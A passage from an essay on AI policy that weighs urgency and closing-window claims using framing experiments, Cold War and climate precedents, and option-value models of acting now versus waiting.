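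### When does urgency win?

In these cases, urgency displaced deliberation mainly where one person or company could act alone. OpenAI set its own testing schedule, and Trump needed nobody's agreement to declare an energy emergency or restrict Anthropic's models. Appeals to urgency usually failed when a decision needed wide agreement. The moratorium collapsed in the Senate, and a single objection stopped Warner's bill.

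Safeguards seem to have become weaker or stronger depending on which danger people had in mind. People who feared China mostly called for fewer rules, while those who feared what AI itself could do mostly called for more. Mythos's ability to hack into software probably mattered because officials who had dismissed forecasts of superintelligence could hardly dismiss a capability that already existed.

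A handful of cases can disprove the claim that urgency always displaces deliberation, but can't show how often it does. These cases are all American, Trump is responsible for several of them, and they are well known because something dramatic happened. A model that gets its full six months of testing doesn't make the news. Most of the cases also have other explanations, such as lobbying, party loyalty and the wish to make money. Researchers could test the claim better by recording whether opponents of each state AI bill from 2024 to 2026 used the China argument, then comparing how often bills passed with and without it. They could also compare how long each developer tested each model with how close its nearest competitor was at the time. Companies already have most of the figures for that second comparison.

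## Does crisis framing change what people support?

People who warn of an emergency or a race usually hope to win support for something, and survey experiments can test whether the warning works. Researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then ask everyone the same questions, so any difference in the answers beyond chance comes from the texts. In experiments on AI, alarming texts have made people somewhat more worried but have rarely changed which policies they want.

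### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics of extinction warnings say the warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones, rewritten by ChatGPT in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone even.

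Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

| Belief | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (not significant) |
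| Immediate harm is likely | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four would have passed the usual 5 per cent test by chance, so the table uses significance levels corrected for the number of tests. The one result that supported the critics, the fall of 0.42, did not recur in the larger third study. The rise in fear of existential harm did recur on the five-point scale, but it was small, about 7 per cent of the scale's range. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

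The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fearing one danger makes them fear others less. But many critics are more concerned about legislators' time and research money than about newspaper readers. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether attention to one danger diverts that time and money from others.

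Extinction may also be a poor subject for a campaign. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans random sets of four messages, drawn from 18, and asked which were most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction came last. The test only ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't measure whether any of them persuades people. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public against AI's dangers, advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children, which is the kind of advice Soares rejects.

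### Does a nearer deadline matter?

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang divided 2,440 Americans into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten jobs in a wide range of professions, but each was given a different arrival date: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no forecast.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) found that nearer dates did not generally make people more worried about losing their jobs, and that they did not raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Together, the three forecasts increased concern about unemployment but did not change policy preferences. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry on its own. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) suggests this may be because people found that date more believable.

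The result is some evidence against the view that the public will demand action once it hears how little time is left. But it concerns unemployment, and people may respond differently to a predicted date for losing control of AI. A forecast of 2026 also sounded more far-fetched in early 2024 than a forecast of 2028 does now.

People who fear AI more tend to want stricter rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences in several countries, respondents who thought AI riskier more strongly preferred safety over innovation. This correlation may not be causal, since a cautious temperament could produce both the fear and the preference. Even if fear does change what people want, one short text may not increase it enough to measurably change their policy views.

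### The arms race

Zhang had tested the race claim earlier, with Allan Dafoe, in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, every respondent first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Three groups then read a short news article as well:

- A National Security Council official wanted heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China.
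- Elon Musk warned that the race could make a catastrophic war more likely.
- Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and appealed for AI that would serve all of humanity.

Respondents then judged a statement supporting more investment in military AI, even if this made the race worse, and another supporting cooperation with China, even if the United States lost some of its advantages as a result.

Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with the call for military investment by 27 per cent. Hawking's very similar warning did not, so the result may be partly due to the messenger or to chance. The official's article changed little, although it made the argument that American politicians now use most. The control group had also read that a race was beginning, so the experiment can't show the effect of the words "arms race" alone.

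A later experiment in China did compare people who had read about the rivalry with people who had not. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports that internet users became more willing to share their data with private companies after being reminded of the AI competition or of American sanctions. Nationalism probably explains the effect, which was stronger among men and graduates. So talk of a race can affect what people are willing to give up, at least when it is their own data and a foreign government has just restricted their country's companies.

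Opinion polls show what people already believe about the AI race, though they can't isolate the effect of a frame. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found in June that 36 per cent of Americans thought China was ahead in AI and 12 per cent thought the United States was, although measurements of models put the United States ahead. A warning about falling behind therefore matches what many Americans already believe. In the same survey, 43 per cent called American leadership in AI extremely or very important.

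When pollsters ask people to choose between AI safety and staying ahead, the answer depends a good deal on the choice they offer. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 voters in April 2026 chose stricter rules even when the question included the risk of falling behind. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, describes a Politico poll from that September in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down and perhaps fall behind.

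Support seems to shrink as the downsides of caution become clearer, but these polls also differ in date and sample, and only an experiment could separate the causes. The wording may also matter, since few people would oppose an option described as "careful".

Americans are less concerned about competing with China than their president is. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of 2,140 adults held that view in late September, including 54 per cent of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

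### "Climate emergency"

USC Schaeffer's *If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change* describes a survey of 5,137 Americans that compared "climate emergency" and "climate crisis" with the older terms "climate change" and "global warming". The older terms aroused at least as much concern and urgency. The newer terms did not make people more willing to act or to support climate policies.

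An earlier experiment by researchers at Rutgers and the University of Michigan tested competing terms for climate change, including "climate emergency", in tweets of news stories. Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) reports that the choice of term had no effect on fear, hope, policy support or intended political action. According to Grist, "climate emergency" in one instance made the news organisation seem slightly less trustworthy.

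Changing one word is a weak test of emergency framing, because reading "climate emergency" instead of "climate change" tells people nothing new about the danger or the time left. These studies also asked about support for climate policy in general, most of which is ordinary legislation. Someone who supports a carbon tax equally under either wording might still feel differently about solar geoengineering if a government declared an emergency.

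### Officials hear urgent claims every week

The evidence about officials here comes from observation and testimony, not experiment. Seifert, in *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency*, describes being told to warn diplomats that humanity could be over in two or three years. Seifert thinks the warning would fail because officials constantly hear from experts who predict a catastrophe unless governments act within two to four years. Officials can't investigate every claim, so they rely on perhaps two to five confidants, and their teams learn to resist pressure from outsiders. Most institutions change course only after a shock.

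Seifert concludes that officials already have too much urgency. They need someone who understands their current problem and can suggest a step their superiors might approve next week. An international treaty is rarely such a step. Many local American policymakers reported feeling underprepared and poorly informed about AI in 2022 and 2023, though a majority favoured government oversight, and more alarm would not have helped them decide which rules to write.

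A weakness of this argument as advice is that becoming useful to an official takes time, and there may not be enough if the deadline is real. Seifert would sometimes risk ruining the relationship, but expects that pressure from an outsider will usually achieve nothing.

Urgent appeals that invoke China have a better reputation in Washington. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer of an "open secret" there: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." This fits Seifert's account, because officials already worry about rivalry with China, so an advocate who mentions it is starting from their concerns. Sacks's claim is an exaggeration, though, since invoking China did not save the moratorium on state AI laws. Mythos, which prompted the White House to review new models, was much closer to the shock Seifert describes than to a persuasive speech.

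Governments can also declare an emergency without agreeing to anything expensive, and then carry on much as before. *Climate emergency and securitization politics* (Albert, 2022) reports that by August 2022, 2,252 jurisdictions in 39 countries had declared a climate emergency, including 18 national governments. In most cases, the declarations had led at best to incremental plans. Some may have laid the groundwork for later policies, and nobody knows what these governments would have done without them.

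### What happens to trust when a deadline passes?

If someone keeps announcing deadlines that pass without incident, people may stop listening before a real one arrives. A failed warning should reduce trust more if it was made with more confidence.

Suppose a listener gives even odds that a forecaster is good. A good forecaster's confident predictions come true 80 per cent of the time and a bad one's 20 per cent. After one miss, the chance that the forecaster is good falls from 50 per cent to:

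(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20 per cent

Now suppose that the forecaster had given only a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and that a bad forecaster says this when the true chance is 1 per cent. If no disaster comes, the result is:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 48 per cent

The listener has learned almost nothing, so they should trust the forecaster nearly as much as before. Real listeners will probably lose more trust than that, because they often hear the date without the probability, as newspaper readers did with *AI 2027*.

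None of the experiments above followed people past a deadline, so they give only indirect evidence about real listeners. The 2060 forecast worried people more than the 2026 one did, which suggests that some people discount an alarming date before it arrives. The term "climate emergency" also reduced trust slightly, without any missed deadline.

On the other hand, the public does not appear to have tired of warnings about AI after three years. Swartz found majorities for stricter rules in both March 2025 and April 2026, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. These results are only a weak test of whether false alarms erode trust, because AI advanced quickly in those years and many of the warnings came to look more plausible. A stronger test would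 come if 2027 and 2028 passed without a superhuman AI researcher.

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang told one group of respondents that transformative AI would arrive in 2026. If they can still reach their respondents in 2027, they could ask whether that group believes the next forecast less than the other groups do.

### One more headline

A ten-minute experiment measures the effect of one more warning on people who have already heard many. All of Hoes and Gilardi's participants, including the control group, had lived through a year of news about AI and extinction before the experiment began. That earlier news could therefore have had a large effect even if the groups differed only slightly.

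Crisis framing may also add little urgency because most voters already feel it. Balara (2026) reports that 77 per cent of voters in May called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. A message can't do much to change the opinions of people who already agree with it, though it might lead them to give the issue higher priority.

The effects that do appear often fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effects of both AI and human persuaders on people's views shrank substantially within months, and a rise in charitable donations was no longer detectable at follow-up. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) draws on 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, some of whom could sign real petitions or give money. AI persuasion changed both attitudes and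 behaviour, but its effects on one did not correlate with its effects on the other, so opinions are a poor guide to what people will do. Both studies used conversations, which engage people far more than headlines do, so there is little reason to expect a headline's effects to last longer.

Hearing a claim repeatedly might lead people to accept it or to stop listening, and in ordinary life they also hear opposing views. Years of warnings can also have effects that surveys of individuals don't capture, such as changing which bills legislators draft or which research topics students choose.

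A better experiment would last at least a year. Researchers could randomly vary how often people received warnings, include some warnings with dates that would pass during the study, and give other participants the opposing case. They would then need to ask whether participants supported a particular bill, with its costs stated, and record who wrote to a legislator about it.

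## How did earlier closing-window claims turn out?

Nobody knows yet how people will react if the dates in today's AI forecasts pass quietly, but many older deadlines have passed. For each, we can ask whether the threat was real, whether the date was right, whether haste helped and how soon people could have known. Two of the best-known cases concern rivals. Belfield, in *Are you really in a race?*, offers the fear of a German atomic bomb and the American "missile gap" as cautionary tales for AI, because in both, well-meaning and brilliant people raced against a totalitarian rival that was not racing. Other cases concern hazards, such as ozone depletion and climate change, which governments handled very differently from each other.

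### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilárd, warning President Roosevelt that the discovery could lead to extremely powerful bombs. The fear was reasonable because Germany had uranium, a strong chemical industry and Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists alive.

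But by the end of 1942, the Germans had concluded that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued their research but never turned it into an industrial programme. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build a bomb, got going at about the time the Germans reached that conclusion.

The Allies took about two years to find this out. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a team called Alsos behind the advancing armies to learn how close Germany was to building a bomb, according to the museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014). In Strasbourg in November 1944, the team's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, found a large collection of papers, including correspondence with Heisenberg, according to HistoryNet. Goudsmit concluded from them that Germany had no bomb.

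Someone on the Allied side may have known about the German decision much earlier. *The Griffin*, a 1986 book by Arnold Kramish, says that a British spy, Paul Rosbaud, reported it during the war. The conference abstract *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* calls this account "thinly documented", so it is weak evidence that Allied leaders ignored the truth. Those leaders also had little practice at judging a rival's research, because scientific intelligence was itself a product of that war, according to Houghton's dissertation on the subject.

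Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. When he learned late in 1944 that there wouldn't be one, he asked to leave. He was the only scientist to resign, and officials pressed him to keep his reason secret. Rotblat later recalled that some colleagues stayed to see whether the theory worked, some to help shorten the war with Japan, and others because they worried about their careers. None of these reasons depended on Germany, which surrendered two months before the first test.

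Starting the project was a sensible precaution, because a Nazi monopoly on atomic bombs would have been terrible even if it was unlikely. The failure came later, when the fear proved wrong and nobody had settled in advance what should happen in that case. By then the project had factories, a budget and another enemy. An AI company founded to get ahead of a careless rival is in a similar position once it has customers and shareholders. The case is a weaker guide to whether the AI race is real, because China's companies publish their models and anyone can test them.

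### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

The number came from an earlier Air Force forecast of about 500 Soviet long-range bombers. Analysts had based it partly on counting 28 at a Moscow air show and assuming that about as many again existed. CIA economists then studied the bombers' tail numbers and found that the factory was making them in batches of five, not ten. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, that when the bomber forecast collapsed, the Air Force essentially replaced "bombers"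 with "ICBMs" and kept the 500.

By February 1960 the agencies had lowered their forecast, but it was still far too high. The table compares that forecast with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had, using figures from a CIA history that Bird and Bird also reprint.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
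| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The forecast of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The missile gap favoured the United States, which had 42 ICBMs and 80 missiles on submarines at that time, according to the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*.

Several people gained from the claim. The Air Force wanted a larger missile force. Thomas Lanphier of Convair, which made America's Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington, a presidential hopeful, that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. John F. Kennedy said during his 1960 campaign that the Soviets would lead in missiles in the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, he told his son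 that the real number mattered less than what Americans believed.

Estimates from interested parties can still be worth considering. The Army and Navy predicted only about 50 Soviet missiles for mid-1961, which was the closest of the official estimates, but colleagues dismissed the figure partly because a small Soviet force would have suited those services' own budgets. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, recalls believing that the Air Force had misread the data in good faith.

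### Clues people explained away

By the summer of 1958, there were signs that the forecast of 100 Soviet missiles by 1959 or 1960 was wrong. The CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests, and Lanphier knew from Convair's experience that a missile needed at least twenty before it was ready for use. He mistakenly concluded that the CIA's count was wrong.

In early 1960 the CIA still had not identified a single Soviet launch site outside the test range. Roland Inlow, one of its analysts, estimated that a force of 500 missiles would take up to half a million construction workers, who would have been hard to hide. Intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers, replied that the Soviets were concealing missiles in barns and monasteries. The CIA later admitted in a review that its estimators had decided that missiles could exist without firm evidence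 of deployment. That reasoning is fair before anyone has looked, but it becomes less convincing with each search that finds nothing. British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence and came closer to the truth, so American assumptions probably contributed to the error.

Better evidence settled the question of the missile gap. In August 1960 a satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. The following spring, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, called the gap a hoax. In September 1961 US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet missile launchers.

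### What the United States built anyway

Soon after taking office in January 1961, and before the missile gap claim was corrected, Kennedy ordered faster work on the Polaris submarine missile and on the "entire missile program" (U.S. Naval Institute, 1961). Within about a month, McNamara had found that the gap was in America's favour and told reporters so in what he thought was a private conversation. Kennedy still added ten Polaris submarines and 150 land-based Minuteman missiles that spring, according to Time's *Defense*.

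In September 1961 McNamara estimated that the Soviets had 25 to 50 launchers, yet he recommended having about 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. He had other reasons for wanting them, including a list of 1,350 to 2,200 Soviet targets. McNamara (1967) confirmed in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* that the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 Polaris missiles.

The correction helped limit the build-up. The Air Force had wanted 2,600 Minuteman missiles by 1967, and McNamara calculated that his plan would save about $10 billion over five years compared with what the Air Force and Navy proposed. He also had factories prepare to make more than 60 missiles a month, so that the country could order more if the Soviets surprised it. New missiles would then take about 26 months to arrive. By Lenton's formula, McNamara could safely wait as long as satellites gave him more than 26 months'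 warning. Keeping the option to order more missiles cost much less than buying every missile the worst case might require.

Some of the rushed weapons building was useful even though there was no missile gap. Missiles in submarines and underground silos are hard to destroy in a surprise attack, so they made such an attack less tempting. But the size of the American lead also frightened Soviet leaders, and many historians count it among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

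A similar mistake about AI would be harder to correct, because satellite photographs can show a data centre but not what the models inside it can do. An intelligence agency might therefore overestimate or underestimate a rival's AI for years.

### The hole in the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. They calculated that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but worldwide production continued.

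In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. NASA scientists found the same loss in satellite data covering most of Antarctica. Their software had flagged the low readings as possible errors.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 28 months after Farman's paper. They built on a framework treaty they had agreed on two months before the paper. When they signed, scientists still disagreed about the cause of the hole, which some blamed on air currents or the solar cycle. Research aircraft flying through the hole from Chile that month found that ozone fell sharply where chlorine compounds rose, but the scientists announced this only after the signing.

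At first, countries agreed only to freeze their use of the main CFCs and halve it by about 1999, which would not have stopped chlorine from building up. But the treaty required a review of the evidence at least every four years, starting in 1990, and let members vote for faster cuts without ratifying a new agreement. In 1990 they decided to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought that forward to 1996. They also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty and paid for poorer members to switch.

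The threat to the ozone layer from CFCs was real, and in Antarctica it was worse than the models had predicted. No particular year was the last chance to act. Acting quickly still helped, because CFCs stay in the air for decades and each year of production added to damage that would last beyond the lifetimes of the people who caused it. The ozone hole still opens each spring, and in their 2022 assessment scientists expected Antarctic ozone to recover to its 1980 level by about 2066.

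Controlling CFCs was an easier problem than controlling AI. A handful of chemical companies made most of the CFCs and could sell the substitutes, and no army gained an advantage from using CFCs. Inspectors could measure CFCs in tonnes, but there is no agreed unit for dangerous AI capability. Governments could still copy the approach by agreeing on an initial limit and setting dates to tighten it.

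### "Twelve years left"

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported that warming was likely to reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052, 12 to 34 years later, if it continued at its current rate. Newspapers took the lower figure and reported that the world had 12 years to prevent a climate catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces this deadline back to 1992, when governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Negotiators expressed the danger as a temperature, scientists converted the temperature into a carbon budget, and others converted the budget into years.

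Asayama and colleagues make several arguments against such deadlines:

- Politicians who face a deadline may extend it instead of meeting it. They can allow temperatures to pass 1.5 °C for a while, or use solar geoengineering to borrow time that later generations must repay by removing carbon from the air.
- A countdown suggests a cliff edge, although most damage from warming is likely to be gradual or intermittent. When no disaster comes on the day, people may stop trusting climate science.
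- A single number draws attention away from whether a policy is fair.
- Emergency language can help someone justify authoritarian rule.

They concede that the deadline may have increased the sense of urgency, and cite the youth climate movement as evidence. But the school strikes had begun two months before the report, so the deadline did not start them, though it may have helped them grow.

The climate blogger Sou (2019) replies in *Don't kill climate deadlines* that a deadline follows from a target. Staying below 1.5 °C means cutting emissions by 45 per cent by 2030 and reaching net zero by 2050. People who will accept more warming can set later dates, but they will face more damage. This is a good defence of deadlines as a planning tool, since no government can build a new power system without dates, but it doesn't justify the headline, which left out the target and made 2030 sound like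 the end.

In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in *Nature* that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions continued to rise beyond 2020, or even stayed level. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) revisited the essay on its third anniversary and discussed what should happen next. Emissions fell during the pandemic and then climbed again. The more ambitious goal, 1.5 °C, now looks almost out of reach, so the warning was largely right about that goal. But anyone who had read it as a prediction of disaster in 2020 would have called it a false alarm.

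The "twelve years" claim may turn out the same way, as a fairly good estimate of when warming reaches 1.5 °C but a bad estimate of when catastrophe begins. It is easy to confuse the two kinds of date with AI as well, by repeating a forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 as a forecast of disaster that year.

### What separated sound urgency from false

| Case | Independent evidence | Could people adjust the remedy? | When did they check again? |
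|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | Very little before November 1944 | Yes, but they had no plan for stopping | Late 1944, and the work continued |
| Missile gap | Little before the satellites of August 1960 | Yes, through each year's orders | September 1961, and the build-up continued on a smaller scale than the Air Force wanted |
| Ozone | British ground stations and American satellites | Yes, by vote | At least every four years from 1990 |
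| "12 years" | Strong for warming, none for a cliff edge in 2030 | Yes, by revising emission targets | Scientists update the estimates, but the slogan stayed the same |

Both false alarms about rivals rested on what an enemy could do. As the Arms Control Association points out, Americans compared the missiles the Soviets could build with the missiles the United States planned to build, which made the Soviets look stronger than they were. The Pentagon did not begin to present what the Soviets would probably do until January 1960. Scientists studying the effect of CFCs on ozone needed only to measure, because they had no rival's intentions or boasts to assess.

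Rechecking the evidence for a threat was not enough by itself to change policy. The Manhattan Project continued after Goudsmit discovered that Germany had no atomic bomb, and Kennedy kept his missile submarine program after satellite photos showed that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles. In both cases, the people in charge had found other reasons to continue. The ozone treaty worked better, partly because its members had agreed on regular reviews before they knew what the evidence would show.

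Four famous cases can't show how often closing-window claims are false. Writers remember the missile gap because it was an embarrassing mistake, and the Montreal Protocol because it was a triumph. The list leaves out warnings that people ignored or that faded without anyone acting. The cases also don't show that fears about rivals are usually exaggerated. American intelligence underestimated the Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about four years before the date analysts had thought most likely. Kaplan describes a naval intelligence chief who had worked on uranium at Oak Ridge during the war and refused for many years afterwards to believe that the Soviets had done it.

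## When is a closing-window claim warranted?

Historians can look up whether there was a missile gap, but the officials who had to decide how many missiles to build could not. Anyone who hears a closing-window claim about AI today is in the officials' position. Six questions help to judge such a claim before its deadline has passed, and a yes to each one supports it:

1. Is the harm likely and large?
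2. Does evidence independent of the claimant support the deadline?
3. Will the proposed act work in time?
4. Would slower or milder alternatives fail?
5. Can people undo the act if it turns out to be a mistake?
6. Is the cause out of the claimant's hands?

If the answer to the first question is no, that is usually a reason to drop the matter, but a no to any other question is more often a reason to do something different. If the only evidence for the deadline is the claimant's word, someone else should check it. If the proposed action would come too late, or a milder one would be enough, people should choose a different action. If nobody could undo the action, the evidence has to be stronger. And if the claimants could remove the cause of the deadline themselves, they should explain why they haven't.

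Much of this comes from the geoengineering debate. Besides listing the three attributes of an emergency, Horton said that before governments used aerosols in one, they should know whether the climate has already crossed the threshold, whether the change is reversible if it has, and whether anyone could detect the threshold approaching if it hasn't.

A remedy that seems to pass the third question can still fail it because of politics. Barrett, Lenton and colleagues (2014), in *Climate engineering reconsidered*, judged each use of aerosols by whether it would work and whether other countries would allow it, and found none that clearly did well on both. For example, spraying aerosols to rescue a failing monsoon might work, but countries that expected harm from it could respond with sanctions, force or particles designed to warm the Earth. AI remedies have a similar problem. A worldwide ban would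 do the most if everybody obeyed it, but it is the hardest to get. A single company could pause immediately, but that would have little effect.

The sixth question is a check against self-deception. Gardiner thinks that people who benefit from causing a problem are prone to "moral corruption", or bending moral argument to suit themselves, and that they should be especially wary of arguments that reduce their own responsibilities. A convenient argument can still be correct, but claimants who could slow the danger themselves and would rather respond in another way need stronger evidence for their claim.

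### What waiting is worth

The real alternative to acting now is to act later and know more, though people often compare acting now with never acting. Option value is the benefit of keeping that choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop natural areas when later generations cannot reverse the decision. If people are unsure what the land will be worth and expect to learn more, waiting can be best even when development looks worthwhile on average. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

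Suppose a town wants to release an insect that eats a weed choking its lake. There is an 80 per cent chance that the insect will eat only the weed, which would be worth 100 to the town. There is a 20 per cent chance that it will also eat crops, and since nobody could recall it, the town would suffer a permanent loss of 400. On average, releasing it now is worth nothing:

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0

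A year of greenhouse trials would show which case holds. If the insect is safe, the town releases it a year late and gains 90. If not, the town keeps it in the greenhouse and neither gains nor loses. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 90 = 72 on average, provided that the weed stays in the lake. If it escapes into the river during the trials, no insect can stop it and the town loses 100. With p as the chance of an escape, waiting is worth:

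(1 − p) × 72 − p × 100 = 72 − 172p

This is better than acting now unless p exceeds about 42 per cent. Someone who demands an immediate release may be right that the window could close and that the insect would probably help, but still be wrong to release it now.

The answer changes if the town can undo a mistake. Suppose it can release insects that die out after one season unless it orders more, so a bad release loses only 40. Acting now is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 40 = 72, the same as waiting would be worth if the window could never close. If there is any chance that the window will close, acting now is better.

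| Loss if the act is a mistake | Value of acting now | Act now if the chance of closure exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 72 | 0% |
| 100 | 60 | 7% |
| 200 | 40 | 19% |
| 400 | 0 | 42% |
| 800 | −80 | 88% |

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), Ben Bernanke concluded that firms in general should make an irreversible investment only when waiting would cost more than the information they would gain is worth.

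In AI, people disagree about which choice is irreversible. Training a model that might escape human control resembles releasing the insect for good, while a short pause resembles releasing the insects that die out. But the OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. A pause may do irreversible harm to patients and to the company that loses its lead. Option value therefore favours whichever choice keeps more options open, which isn't automatically the cautious one. Most people who think loss of control is a serious possibility believe a pause would keep more options open.

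### When waiting teaches nothing

Waiting was worth 72 only because the trials would settle the question. If the town learned nothing during the year, it would have risked the weed's escape for no benefit.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows what follows if AI's harms appear only when people use it. His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b in each, and with probability μ it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The second period counts for a little less than the first, by a factor δ. If people can abandon AI once they see the damage, adopting it fully at once is worthwhile when:

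b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

With a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and δ of 0.9, this holds for any μ below 39 per cent. Without the chance to learn, the limit would be 25 per cent. If people can't abandon AI after adopting it, immediate full adoption is best only when μ is below about 15 per cent. Gans has in mind harms that people can observe and respond to, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, rather than extinction.

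Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about a new technology's risks over time, and conclude that it should adopt the technology gradually. They find that if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress should lead to slower adoption, whereas most people who hear that AI is speeding up conclude the opposite.

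The value of the time gained by pausing frontier development depends on how much safety research achieves. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this using the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. One rule Gan tests reserves most of a company's computing power for customers and safety research, which delays the final model by a year. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer living with dangerous models. Under ten other sets of assumptions about safety research, it lowers the chance by 15 to 71 points. The inputs are guesses, so the exact figures mean little. But Gan proves more generally that permanently slowing capability research adds risk if safety research is useless and models are dangerous merely by existing.

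People can also pay to learn sooner. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how businesses adopt AI, treats a pilot project as a third choice beside committing and waiting. It explains that a firm that only waits keeps its flexibility but builds no ability of its own. It also cites a warning that postponing a decision preserves an option only if there is a credible right to act later and a limit to the losses. A government that postpones an AI law without hiring anyone who could enforce one isn't keeping its options open.

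### How much time is left for scrutiny?

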